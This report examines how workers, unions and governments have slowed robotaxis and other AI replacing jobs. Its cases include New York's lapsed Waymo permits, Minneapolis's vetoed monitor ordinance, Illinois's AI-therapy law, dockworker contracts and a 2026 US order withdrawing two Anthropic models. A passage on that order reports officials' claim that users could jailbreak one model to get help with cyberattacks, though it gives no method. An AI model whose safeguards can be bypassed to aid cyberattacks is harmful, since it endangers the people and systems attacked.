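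Robotaxis had less than 1% of the American ride-hailing market in 2025, so most drivers have lost little work to them so far. Goldman Sachs expected their share to reach about 8% by 2030. The disputes are mostly about whether to allow robotaxis at all, and opponents have started fighting them much earlier than the taxi trade started fighting Uber.

### Ride-hailing drivers become incumbents

Gojek's 200,000 drivers helped save it from a ban in Jakarta, but Waymo has no drivers to defend it, so it has to look for supporters elsewhere. In New York it funds A Better Road Forward, a group launched in September 2026. The group's advisers include a former speaker of the city council, a leader of the civil-rights group NAACP in Buffalo and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026).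 Uber also had civil-rights allies in New York in 2015, but thousands of people there were already earning money from it.

App drivers are now in much the same position as taxi drivers were in 2012. New York's taxi commission licenses close to 180,000 drivers, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). The city has limited new for-hire cars since 2018, so existing drivers have some protection to defend. Taxi and app drivers also face a common threat for the first time. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance represents more than 20,000 drivers from both groups. Its leader, Bhairavi Desai, said Uber had threatened drivers' working conditions, whereas robotaxis threatened "the idea of this job at all", according to Nessen's *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (2026).

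Uber has also changed sides. It wants any company offering driverless rides to run a "hybrid network" that also uses human drivers, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026). Uber has pressed lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., to slow fully driverless services. In New Jersey, it proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot.

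Waymo could not meet that rule with its own cars. For every 15 driverless rides, human drivers would have to provide 85, so Waymo would probably have to join a network like Uber's. Uber and the drivers therefore both want to slow Waymo, but their long-term aims differ. The drivers want to keep the work, while Uber has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies and mainly needs to remain the app that passengers open. Manny Pastreich, who leads the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU in New York, told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and the drivers had helped to delay robotaxis, but he isn't counting on Uber's support to last.

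### Why delay now helps the opponents

Uber could start in most cities without permission, and officials then had to try to stop it. In Poland it gained several years this way. Waymo can rarely do the same, because the law in many places requires a person at the wheel. There, a driverless service stays illegal if the legislature does nothing, so a stalled bill or a lapsed permit is enough to keep it out.

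Launching illegally would also be riskier for Waymo than it was for Uber, which could replace any driver who was fined. Waymo runs its own fleet, so the police would know whose cars to seize, as they did with the motorcycle firms in Lagos. A regulator can also stop every car with one order to the company.

Where the law does not clearly require a driver, or a state already issues permits, opponents have to act.

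| Place | Who must agree to a driverless service | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The state legislature, then state and city regulators | It stays illegal |
| Massachusetts | The state legislature | It stays illegal |
| Minnesota | Disputed, because state law does not mention driverless cars | Disputed |
| California | Two state agencies | Companies with permits carry on |
| London | The national government, with Transport for London's consent | It stays illegal |

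Delay also has disadvantages for opponents, because Waymo can use the time to expand in other cities, collect safety data and win over visitors. The company already says that thousands of New Yorkers have tried the service elsewhere and want it at home. Uber similarly told reluctant American cities that others had already let it in.

### New York: a plan that lasted a month

New York State requires an operator to sit in any self-driving test car, ready to take control. A company that wants to test in New York City needs permits from both the state and the city, and a taxi service also needs a licence from the taxi commission, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. In August 2025, under Mayor Eric Adams, the city let Waymo test eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn.

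In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run commercial robotaxis without drivers, but only outside New York City. Towns and cities would have chosen whether to take part, the state would have set the conditions, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee (Streetsblog Empire State, *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs*, 2026).

Leaving out New York City did not reassure its drivers. Desai expected Waymo to expand beyond a small service in Rochester, because most of the state's driving jobs were in New York City. She also expected drivers who lost work upstate to look for it in the city. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that starting elsewhere in the state "gives us an opportunity to grow more fans", according to TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. Her remark comes close to describing how a company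 acquires platform power.

Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February. Her spokesperson said conversations with "stakeholders, including in the legislature" had shown it lacked support, according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). The timing surprised people in the state capital because neither chamber had yet published its response to the budget. Karines Reyes, an assembly member who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis, told Streetsblog Empire State that she and her colleagues had not met to discuss the proposal. She assumed people outside the legislature had raised concerns with the governor.

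Jefferson credits an unusual alliance of unions, road-safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports. Popa gives more credit to the taxi lobby. But owners of taxi licences had little at stake in Buffalo or Albany, and the clearest objections on record came from groups that represent workers. Owners may also want different things from drivers, since a medallion owner could profit from robotaxis if New York ever required each one to hold a medallion.

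The Financial Times reporting makes it plausible that Uber wanted the plan to fail, but there is no direct evidence that Hochul dropped it for Uber's sake. Uber and a group it backs reported about $13.8 million of lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026, compared with Waymo's $1.1 million (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). The group's political committee spent another $12 million supporting Hochul's primary campaign. But Uber spent the money mainly to get a change to car insurance law, which it won. Waymo also had much less to lobby for after February, so the withdrawal may partly explain the gap in spending.

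In New York City, opponents of driverless taxis had an ally in the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In 2021 he went on a 15-day hunger strike with taxi drivers to demand relief from their medallion debts, according to Documented's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Hit NYC Streets, Sparking Concerns for Taxi Drivers*. City & State (2025) reported that the outgoing administration extended Waymo's city permit to the end of March 2026, which left the next decision to Mamdani.

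Mamdani may never have had to make that decision. The city and state permits both expired on 31 March, and the city permit would have been useless without the state one. The transport workers' union TWU wrote in its newsletter that the city had declined to renew. Gizmodo reported that when reporters asked Mamdani whether he would renew the permit if the state acted first, he avoided a clear answer and said the city would stand by its workers, including taxi drivers. He could please the drivers without publicly refusing Waymo. In 2015, by contrast, Mayor de Blasio needed the council to vote for a cap on hire cars, and he dropped the proposal after Uber campaigned against him by name.

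By September 2026 no company had approval to run a driverless service in New York State. Reyes's bill to ban robotaxis would change little in practice unless the state first relaxed its existing law.

### Minneapolis: a paid monitor in every car

Minnesota has no law on driverless cars. Some Minneapolis council members think companies may therefore already run them, but Scott Dibble, a state senator who is drafting a statewide law, thinks they may not, because the driving laws assume that a person is responsible for the car. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) describes both views. Because the law was disputed, opponents in Minneapolis could be less confident than those in New York that delay would keep driverless taxis out.

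Waymo began testing in the Minneapolis area in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a person in the driver's seat. Four city council members then proposed an ordinance requiring such cars to keep a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within reach of the steering, brakes and accelerator. Companies would also have needed a city licence. Rogelberg reports that no other American city had proposed such a measure, although several Boston councillors had suggested a human operator requirement in 2025.

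Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban", and a rough calculation supports that description. The company would have to pay a monitor as well as pay for the technology meant to replace a driver. Its ride and fleet figures imply about 18 rides per car per day. If a car runs for 16 hours a day and the monitor earns $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, the monitor would add about $14 to the cost of each ride.

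The council passed the ordinance on 1 October 2026. Mayor Jacob Frey defended his veto the next day, as Longworth reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Frey called the measure a back-door ban and said he wanted "thoughtful regulation for safety". On 15 October seven council members voted to override him, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported that five voted against the override.

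The two sides disagreed about the monitor's purpose. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, wanted to protect the city's thousands of ride-hailing drivers. She also cited robotaxis elsewhere that had blocked emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. Abdurshad Mohammed, an Uber and Lyft driver, told the council that his earnings paid for his family's rent and groceries. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident, thought he might choose a driverless car. He said that drivers sometimes cancelled on him without warning and that other blind people, especially those with service animals, struggled to get rides.

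Combining jobs and safety brought more people into the coalition but made the ordinance easier to attack. If safety were the only goal, a city could stop requiring a monitor once the cars had a good enough record, but protecting jobs means keeping the monitor however safe the cars become. Frey could therefore support safety rules and still reject this one.

The same mayor had lost a similar fight in 2024, when the council voted 10 to 3 to override his veto of a minimum pay rate for ride-hailing drivers. Drivers stood to gain from that law immediately, whereas in 2026 they were trying to prevent a future loss. The council's membership had also changed. The 2024 victory was only partial, because Uber and Lyft threatened to leave and the state replaced the city's rates with lower ones. A state law could overrule Minneapolis on robotaxis in the same way.

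Wonsley promised to try again. The vetoed ordinance would not have taken effect until October 2027, so its supporters still have time to pass another before then. In neighbouring St. Paul, the council asked its planning commission to study robotaxis and suggest rules on safety, data and worker protection.

### Massachusetts: a union in place before the robotaxis

The governor of Massachusetts, Maura Healey, planned to legalise driverless taxis in an economic development bill. Her office dropped the provision in spring 2026 after her economic development secretary met labour leaders, according to Boston Globe reporting summarised in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The labour leaders included representatives of the App Drivers Union, which covers more than 70,000 people.

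Seattle's attempt to let Uber drivers unionise failed in the 2010s. Massachusetts voters approved a state system for drivers to unionise in 2024, and drivers there voted to form their union in May 2026, as Adame reported in *‘This affects our income’* (2026). In the early disputes, Uber's drivers depended on the company to speak for them, according to Collier and colleagues. Massachusetts drivers now have their own organisation, formed before any robotaxi could compete for their passengers.

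The title of Wilkins's article probably overstates what the drivers did. The evidence is a meeting and the removal of one provision, and the secretary said only that hearing from labour, employers and communities was essential. But Mark Fagan, a transport specialist at Harvard, told the Globe that unions were "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The service did not exist in Massachusetts, so no politician there had to take it away from riders.

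The unions have continued to campaign locally. In October 2026 they rallied in Cambridge, across the river from Boston, and several groups warned a city committee about job losses and safety, as Petersen reported in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (2026).

### California: the state decides

Waymo's largest early market was San Francisco, where the city had no power to keep it out. California's motor vehicle department decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides at all hours, although city officials complained that the cars had got in the way of fire crews. Texas had gone further in 2017, the year it overruled Austin on ride-hailing, by barring its cities from regulating driverless cars.

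In California, the state issues permits for driverless taxis, and a bill to give cities some control failed in 2024. In September 2026, San Diego's council called for more safeguards after reports that driverless taxis had impeded emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

State regulators sometimes restrict the companies. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the service. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of US-101, according to a newsletter summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*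 (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

The company had already stopped freeway rides once, in May, and resumed them in July after changing its software. This time it also suspended them in all its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars all use much the same software, so a fault found in one state is a reason to doubt the cars in the others. The order from California's regulator affected service in states where the regulator has no authority.

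California has used this power to protect safety rather than jobs. Waymo can return to the freeways once it proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Unions have had less success there than in New York or Massachusetts. The California Teamsters sued the state in August 2026 over new rules for self-driving lorries, which they say could eventually eliminate about 400,000 jobs, as Bonk reported in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026).

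### Fewer crashes, but new kinds of failure

Waymo told THE CITY that its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, across 170 million driverless miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than cars with human drivers, according to Rogelberg.

The best evidence for New York comes from a corrected report by a Hunter College research team led by the former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz. In July 2026 the team reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and app cars, but it retracted the report after Waymo found serious errors in it. The corrected version found that Waymo had 62% fewer crashes involving an injury and 87% fewer involving a serious injury or death, Nessen reported. Waymo's driverless miles all came from other cities, where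 the streets may be easier to drive. Schwartz argues that New York has unusually many aggressive pedestrians and fast e-bikes, but he now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers.

Opponents mostly cite particular failures. A Waymo car struck a child near a California school, which led to a federal investigation. The company has also admitted that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and stalled Waymo cars blocked streets. A Johns Hopkins analysis, cited by Jefferson, found the industry's safety data limited and inconsistent.

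Both sets of evidence can be right. A driverless fleet may injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers and still fail in ways they rarely do, with many cars stopping at once or making the same mistake. A fire chief has good reason to worry about stopped cars blocking a street, even if average crash rates matter more to someone deciding whether to ride.

The record so far makes safety a weak basis for a permanent ban. A company can fix a software fault and apply again, much as Uber fixed its procedures before each licence hearing in London. Opponents who want to save jobs would then need a law openly meant to protect those jobs, or a legislature that continues to do nothing.

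Opponents of driverless taxis have some public support. In a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, and only 5% had ridden in one. In San Francisco, where people see the cars daily, Waymo cites a survey in which 73% felt safe with them on the streets. That survey is weaker evidence than Pew's because Waymo chose to cite it, and it asked a different question. People may accept a car on their street that they would not ride in. Still, if familiarity makes people more comfortable, New York's opponents have a strong reason to stop even a small pilot in Rochester.

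### Wuhan, India, London and Tokyo

Chinese drivers complained before most American ones did, but their complaints had less effect. By mid-2024 Apollo Go, a service run by the search company Baidu, had more than 400 robotaxis in Wuhan. With discounts, a ride could cost as little as 4 yuan, compared with 18 or more for a similar trip with a driver. A local taxi company appealed to the city to limit the robotaxis, and drivers' complaints spread online. China had about seven million licensed ride-hailing drivers by then, and many were already struggling to find enough passengers.

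Wuhan kept the service, and a local law promoting self-driving vehicles took effect there in March 2025. Beijing's followed a month later. By October 2025 Apollo Go was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week across its cities. The authorities do take an interest in drivers' incomes, and in 2023 several Chinese cities had stopped issuing new ride-hailing permits because they had too many drivers. But this did not protect existing drivers from competition with driverless cars. Unlike Massachusetts drivers, those in Wuhan have no independent union and cannot vote out the officials who make these decisions. The national government also wants to lead the self-driving car industry.

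India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 that India would not allow driverless cars because they would take away jobs, and he repeated this in December 2023. Few governments have refused the technology so openly on employment grounds. The refusal was politically easy because no company had a large fleet ready for Indian roads and no passengers were used to the service. It was also a minister's promise rather than a new law, so a successor could drop it.

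Under a 2024 law, Britain's national government can issue permits for driverless taxis only with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The authority can therefore object before Waymo has any regular riders, whereas millions of people were already using Uber when it first refused that company a licence. But the government has been keen to attract the industry and brought forward the first commercial pilots to spring 2026. London has more than 100,000 licensed private-hire drivers who could lose work.

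Waymo was still preparing to enter London and Tokyo in June 2026, according to Popa. In Tokyo it went to the incumbents first, agreeing in 2024 to work with Nihon Kotsu, one of the city's largest taxi companies, and the taxi app GO. Nihon Kotsu's drivers began driving Waymo's cars manually in 2025 to collect data on the streets. Japan's shortage of drivers makes robotaxis less threatening there than in New York. The arrangement resembles the one Uber accepted in Japan, with a taxi company running the service. Nihon Kotsu can profit from robotaxis whether they fill jobs it cannot fill or replace its current drivers, including those collecting the data.

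## Other work that AI could take over, and who can block it

A robotaxi runs on public streets, where officials can see it and demand a permit, but software that answers a bank's customers or drafts its letters runs on private computers, and the bank rarely needs permission to use it. Outside transport, workers have been most successful at slowing AI where the law already reserves the work for licence holders, or where a union can shut down the whole business. National governments have blocked entire AI models, but over privacy and security rather than jobs.

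| Restriction | Who wanted it | What gave it force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's limits on AI therapy, 2025 | State legislators and social workers | Licensing law and fines | Therapy apps barred, general chatbots still available |
| Limits on automation at eastern American ports, 2025 | The dockworkers' union | A contract won by striking | No full automation until 2030, but partial automation continues |
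| Limits on AI in call centres | Few governments have tried | Very little | Employment is falling worldwide |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | The privacy regulator | Data protection law | Ended within a month |
| American order on two Anthropic models, 2026 | The Commerce Department | Export controls | Ended within three weeks |

### Therapists and other licensed professions

Illinois was one of the first American states to reserve therapy for human therapists. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need a client's written consent if it works from a recorded session. They may not let it counsel clients, make decisions on its own or detect emotions, and they must review and approve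 any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

The act's stated purpose is consumer protection, and it does not mention employment. But Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that it was also designed to protect the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the bill. Therapists had the same advantage as German taxi firms, because their work already required a licence and the state only had to enforce that requirement. Reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice to distressed people also gave legislators a reason to act that was unrelated to therapists' incomes.

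The Illinois law works best against companies that openly sell therapy. The maker of Ash, an app marketed as AI therapy, stopped serving people in the state. But the law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and anyone in Illinois can still describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot. The law's broad definition of therapy might cover some of these conversations, though the state would struggle to police them. Therapists could still lose clients to products that the law barely restricts.

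Other states have protected professional titles or particular decisions. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars AI systems from using the title of nurse. In California, a doctor or other licensed clinician must make the final decision when an insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary. Neither law limits how much of a nurse's or doctor's other work a hospital can automate. American states also bar people without a licence from practising law, but a law firm can buy AI and hire fewer junior lawyers.

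A state can also loosen these rules. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Even where the rules stay strict, a therapist can see more clients if AI writes her notes, so the state may need fewer therapists. Licensing seems to protect a profession's control over its work better than it protects the number of jobs.

### Dockworkers and the power to strike

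The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, won limits on automation from employers instead of a legislature. Its first coastwide strike since 1977 stopped container shipping along both coasts for three days in October 2024. The union settled the following January, a few days before a second strike was due to start. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the deal bars employers from installing equipment "devoid of human interaction" and requires the union's agreement or an arbitrator's decision for any other new technology.

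The union had unusual bargaining power. If taxi drivers strike, passengers can use Uber, but a shipping company cannot easily unload a container ship without dockworkers. One contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping company cannot avoid the union by using another port on the same coast. The contract covers just 24,000 workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Olson expected small groups like this, with a lot at stake, to win. Each day of a strike also hurts thousands of businesses.

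They also had political support. President Biden promised not to use his legal powers to intervene in the strike. Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders in December 2024 and publicly opposed port automation. The union's president gave Trump full credit for the settlement, but he had reason to flatter an incoming president, and the employers were also facing another strike.

Schuler (2025) reports in *Done Deal* that nearly 99% of members voted for the contract. According to the *Master Contract*, published by the employers' alliance USMX, the top basic wage rises from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. The document's article on new technology covers a joint committee, workforce protections and audits.

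The union's leaders had said they would not accept even semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*, but the deal allows it. Some cranes in New Jersey and Virginia already move containers part of the way without an operator, and one worker can supervise several of them by video. Employers must now add one job for each such crane, but a traditional crane needs more than that. In New Jersey the new jobs are in maintenance. Virginia's port planned to add 36 of these cranes to its existing 116, as Labor Notes reports.

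Dockworkers on the West Coast, who belong to a different union, accepted more automation and got compensation. Some terminals there have fully autonomous cranes. The PMA (2025), the West Coast employers' association, describes a plan that guarantees a weekly income to eligible workers, including those who lose work to new technology. Shippers have also paid Eastern dockworkers a royalty on container cargo since 1960 to make up for the jobs that containers eliminated.

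Both arrangements pay the people who do the work, unlike the taxi compensation schemes, which paid for licences. But the eastern contract expires on 30 September 2030, and by then employers will have better machines, which will strengthen their bargaining position.

### Call centres, where employers need no permission

Call-centre workers don't need a licence, and few have a strong union. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

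The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it. But in middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind. TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, says it aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

Call centre workers who change jobs rarely move to a better one. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar roles, where pay was typically 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

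The evidence from Asia is more mixed. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine outsourcing is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though that figure includes software, accounting and other services as well as call centres. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also found that overseas call-centre employment was rising fast. This may be partly because companies are cutting staff in rich countries and sending some of the remaining work abroad. Still, these reports are hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' finding that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk.

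No government seems to have banned AI from call centres or offices to save jobs, but a few have made it harder to replace workers with it. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a worker who collected map data until his employer automated the task with AI and dismissed him. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change that would justify ending his contract. Such a ruling helps people who already have a job, but call centres have high staff turnover, so an employer can cut jobs by not replacing those who leave.

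A Spanish law passed in December 2025 requires large companies to let callers speak to a person if they ask. Customers tired of chatbots far outnumber call-centre workers, and their complaints give the workers some protection, much as tenants' complaints about Airbnb helped hotels. But the rule preserves few jobs if most callers are happy with the software.

Officials may not know when AI has replaced a worker. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers reporting mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the first few months none said yes. Unlike taxi drivers, who can see their competitors on the street, office workers may never learn why a company did not hire them.

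### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, so the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, identify a proper legal basis for training on that data and check users' ages. None of the conditions concerned jobs. OpenAI met the most urgent ones, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

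Individuals could easily avoid the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. The paper also compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

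Later studies estimate less damage. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, but notes that this may be too low because some of them kept using ChatGPT. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced developers at first produced more and better work without ChatGPT. These studies measured different things over a very short period, so they tell us little about how much harm a lasting ban would do.

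According to the same study, many companies forbid such tools on their networks. An employee might get around a national ban on a personal laptop, but a large employer could hardly replace a department with software it had to access illegally. A ban that individuals can easily evade might therefore still protect some jobs.

Italy's brief block achieved more than its later fine. Within weeks of the block, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The regulator fined the company €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

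Italy has also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes this to DeepSeek's failure to engage with European privacy rules. OpenAI, like Uber in London, got its service back by changing it. It could not have done so as easily if the regulator had objected that ChatGPT did people's work too well.

### Washington withdraws two models

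On 12 June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access, including its own foreign employees. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours.

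Officials believed that users could bypass Fable's safeguards ("jailbreak" it) and get help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so it is hard to tell who was right.

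The order's legal basis was also uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal theory plausible but notes that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. No court settled the question, because the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic promised in exchange to search its own systems for weaknesses, tell the authorities about misuse and plan later releases with them. Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company will let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release.

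Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, far more than ever used Uber in one city, but the government still removed it. Users could not help the company in the first few hours because officials did not have to win a vote or wait for a court. There is also little sign that users' complaints brought Fable back. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

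The government soon influenced another release. At its request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. OpenAI got approval for a general launch after the Commerce Department did further testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is still licensing in practice, because companies have seen what happens to one that refuses a request. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports the point. In October the government had still not published its rules, and it was unclear which models they covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

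A state that can delay a model for security reasons could in principle delay one to protect jobs, but it would need a different law. That law would be blunt, because the same model may answer customers' calls, help a doctor and write software. Withdrawing it to save call-centre jobs would take it away from everyone else who uses it.

### Who opposes federal preemption

The federal government could override state laws such as Illinois's, as Texas overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the proposal from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a similar measure to a defence bill also failed. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal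 money from states that had them.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that state lawmakers from both parties said they would keep passing AI laws, and it concluded that the order's effect would depend on the courts. Several Democratic senators, led by Ed Markey, introduced a bill to block federal spending on carrying out the order.

The opposition was much broader than the one Uber faced in state capitals. It included governors and attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups and unions. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, wanted states to remain free to restrict driverless lorries. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who moved to strip out the 2025 proposal, represents Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. Many members of this coalition would probably not have joined a campaign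 about jobs alone.

State legislators gained power when they overruled cities on ride-hailing, but they would lose power under federal preemption. They also have better access to Congress than Austin's councillors had to the Texas legislature, and senators have to win statewide elections.

Preemption would affect some restrictions more than others. The 2025 proposal exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else. Under such an exemption, Illinois might keep its licence requirement for therapy but lose its rules on how therapists use AI. The dockworkers' limits would probably survive, because they come from a private contract.

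### Would another country take the work?

The most common objection to all such limits is that rival countries will not adopt them. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American restrictions on new models could hand Chinese companies a victory. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned two weeks later that departing from a pro-innovation strategy put the country at risk in the AI race.

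History gives this argument some support. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that European rulers long blocked machines that threatened workers because they feared unrest. Britain's government changed sides once it feared falling behind other countries more than it feared riots. In 1812 it made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who were destroying the machines. The Luddites could not vote, and Frey thinks workers who can may have more success.

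The objection is strongest for work that can move elsewhere. If the Philippines restricted AI in its call centres, American clients could send their business to a country that did not. Ports are partly exposed because some cargo can travel through Canada or the West Coast instead, and the PMA argues that automated terminals attract more trade. But a therapy client in Chicago or a taxi passenger in Boston cannot easily buy the service from China. A country can also limit AI in local services while its companies keep developing the models and selling them abroad.

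Even so, the limits have costs. People pay more for a protected service or go without it, and companies that cannot learn from customers at home may fall behind those that can. The costs are usually small in any one occupation, so governments can bear them for a few well-organised groups. The costs would grow quickly if governments tried to protect most office work.

### How often resistance has worked

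Organised opponents have slowed many technologies. In a 2009 article, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 20 technologies spread through 23 countries over two centuries. They reasoned that lobbies should matter most when a new technology has a close predecessor, whose producers have something to lose. They found that political institutions that make it easier to erect barriers slowed such technologies substantially more than those without a close predecessor.

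Comin and Hobijn inferred the lobbying from this pattern without observing it directly, but their result fits the AI cases fairly well. Therapists and dockworkers can identify a particular product that would replace them. A general-purpose model takes over a few tasks in hundreds of occupations, so no single trade has as clear a reason to fight it.

In a 2017 Pew survey, 58% of Americans thought there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. A 2022 Spanish study by Aina Gallego and colleagues found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to technology wanted governments to slow it down. They were no more supportive of compensation than other workers, so offering it may not reduce their resistance.

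But support for limits may weaken as AI improves. In 2025 the Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley asked Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating about 30% of them with AI as it was then, and 58% if AI could do the work better and more cheaply. They objected on moral grounds to automating only about 12%, including therapists, childcare workers and clergy. Illinois therapists may therefore keep public support even if AI becomes better at their job, but call-centre workers probably can't rely on that support.
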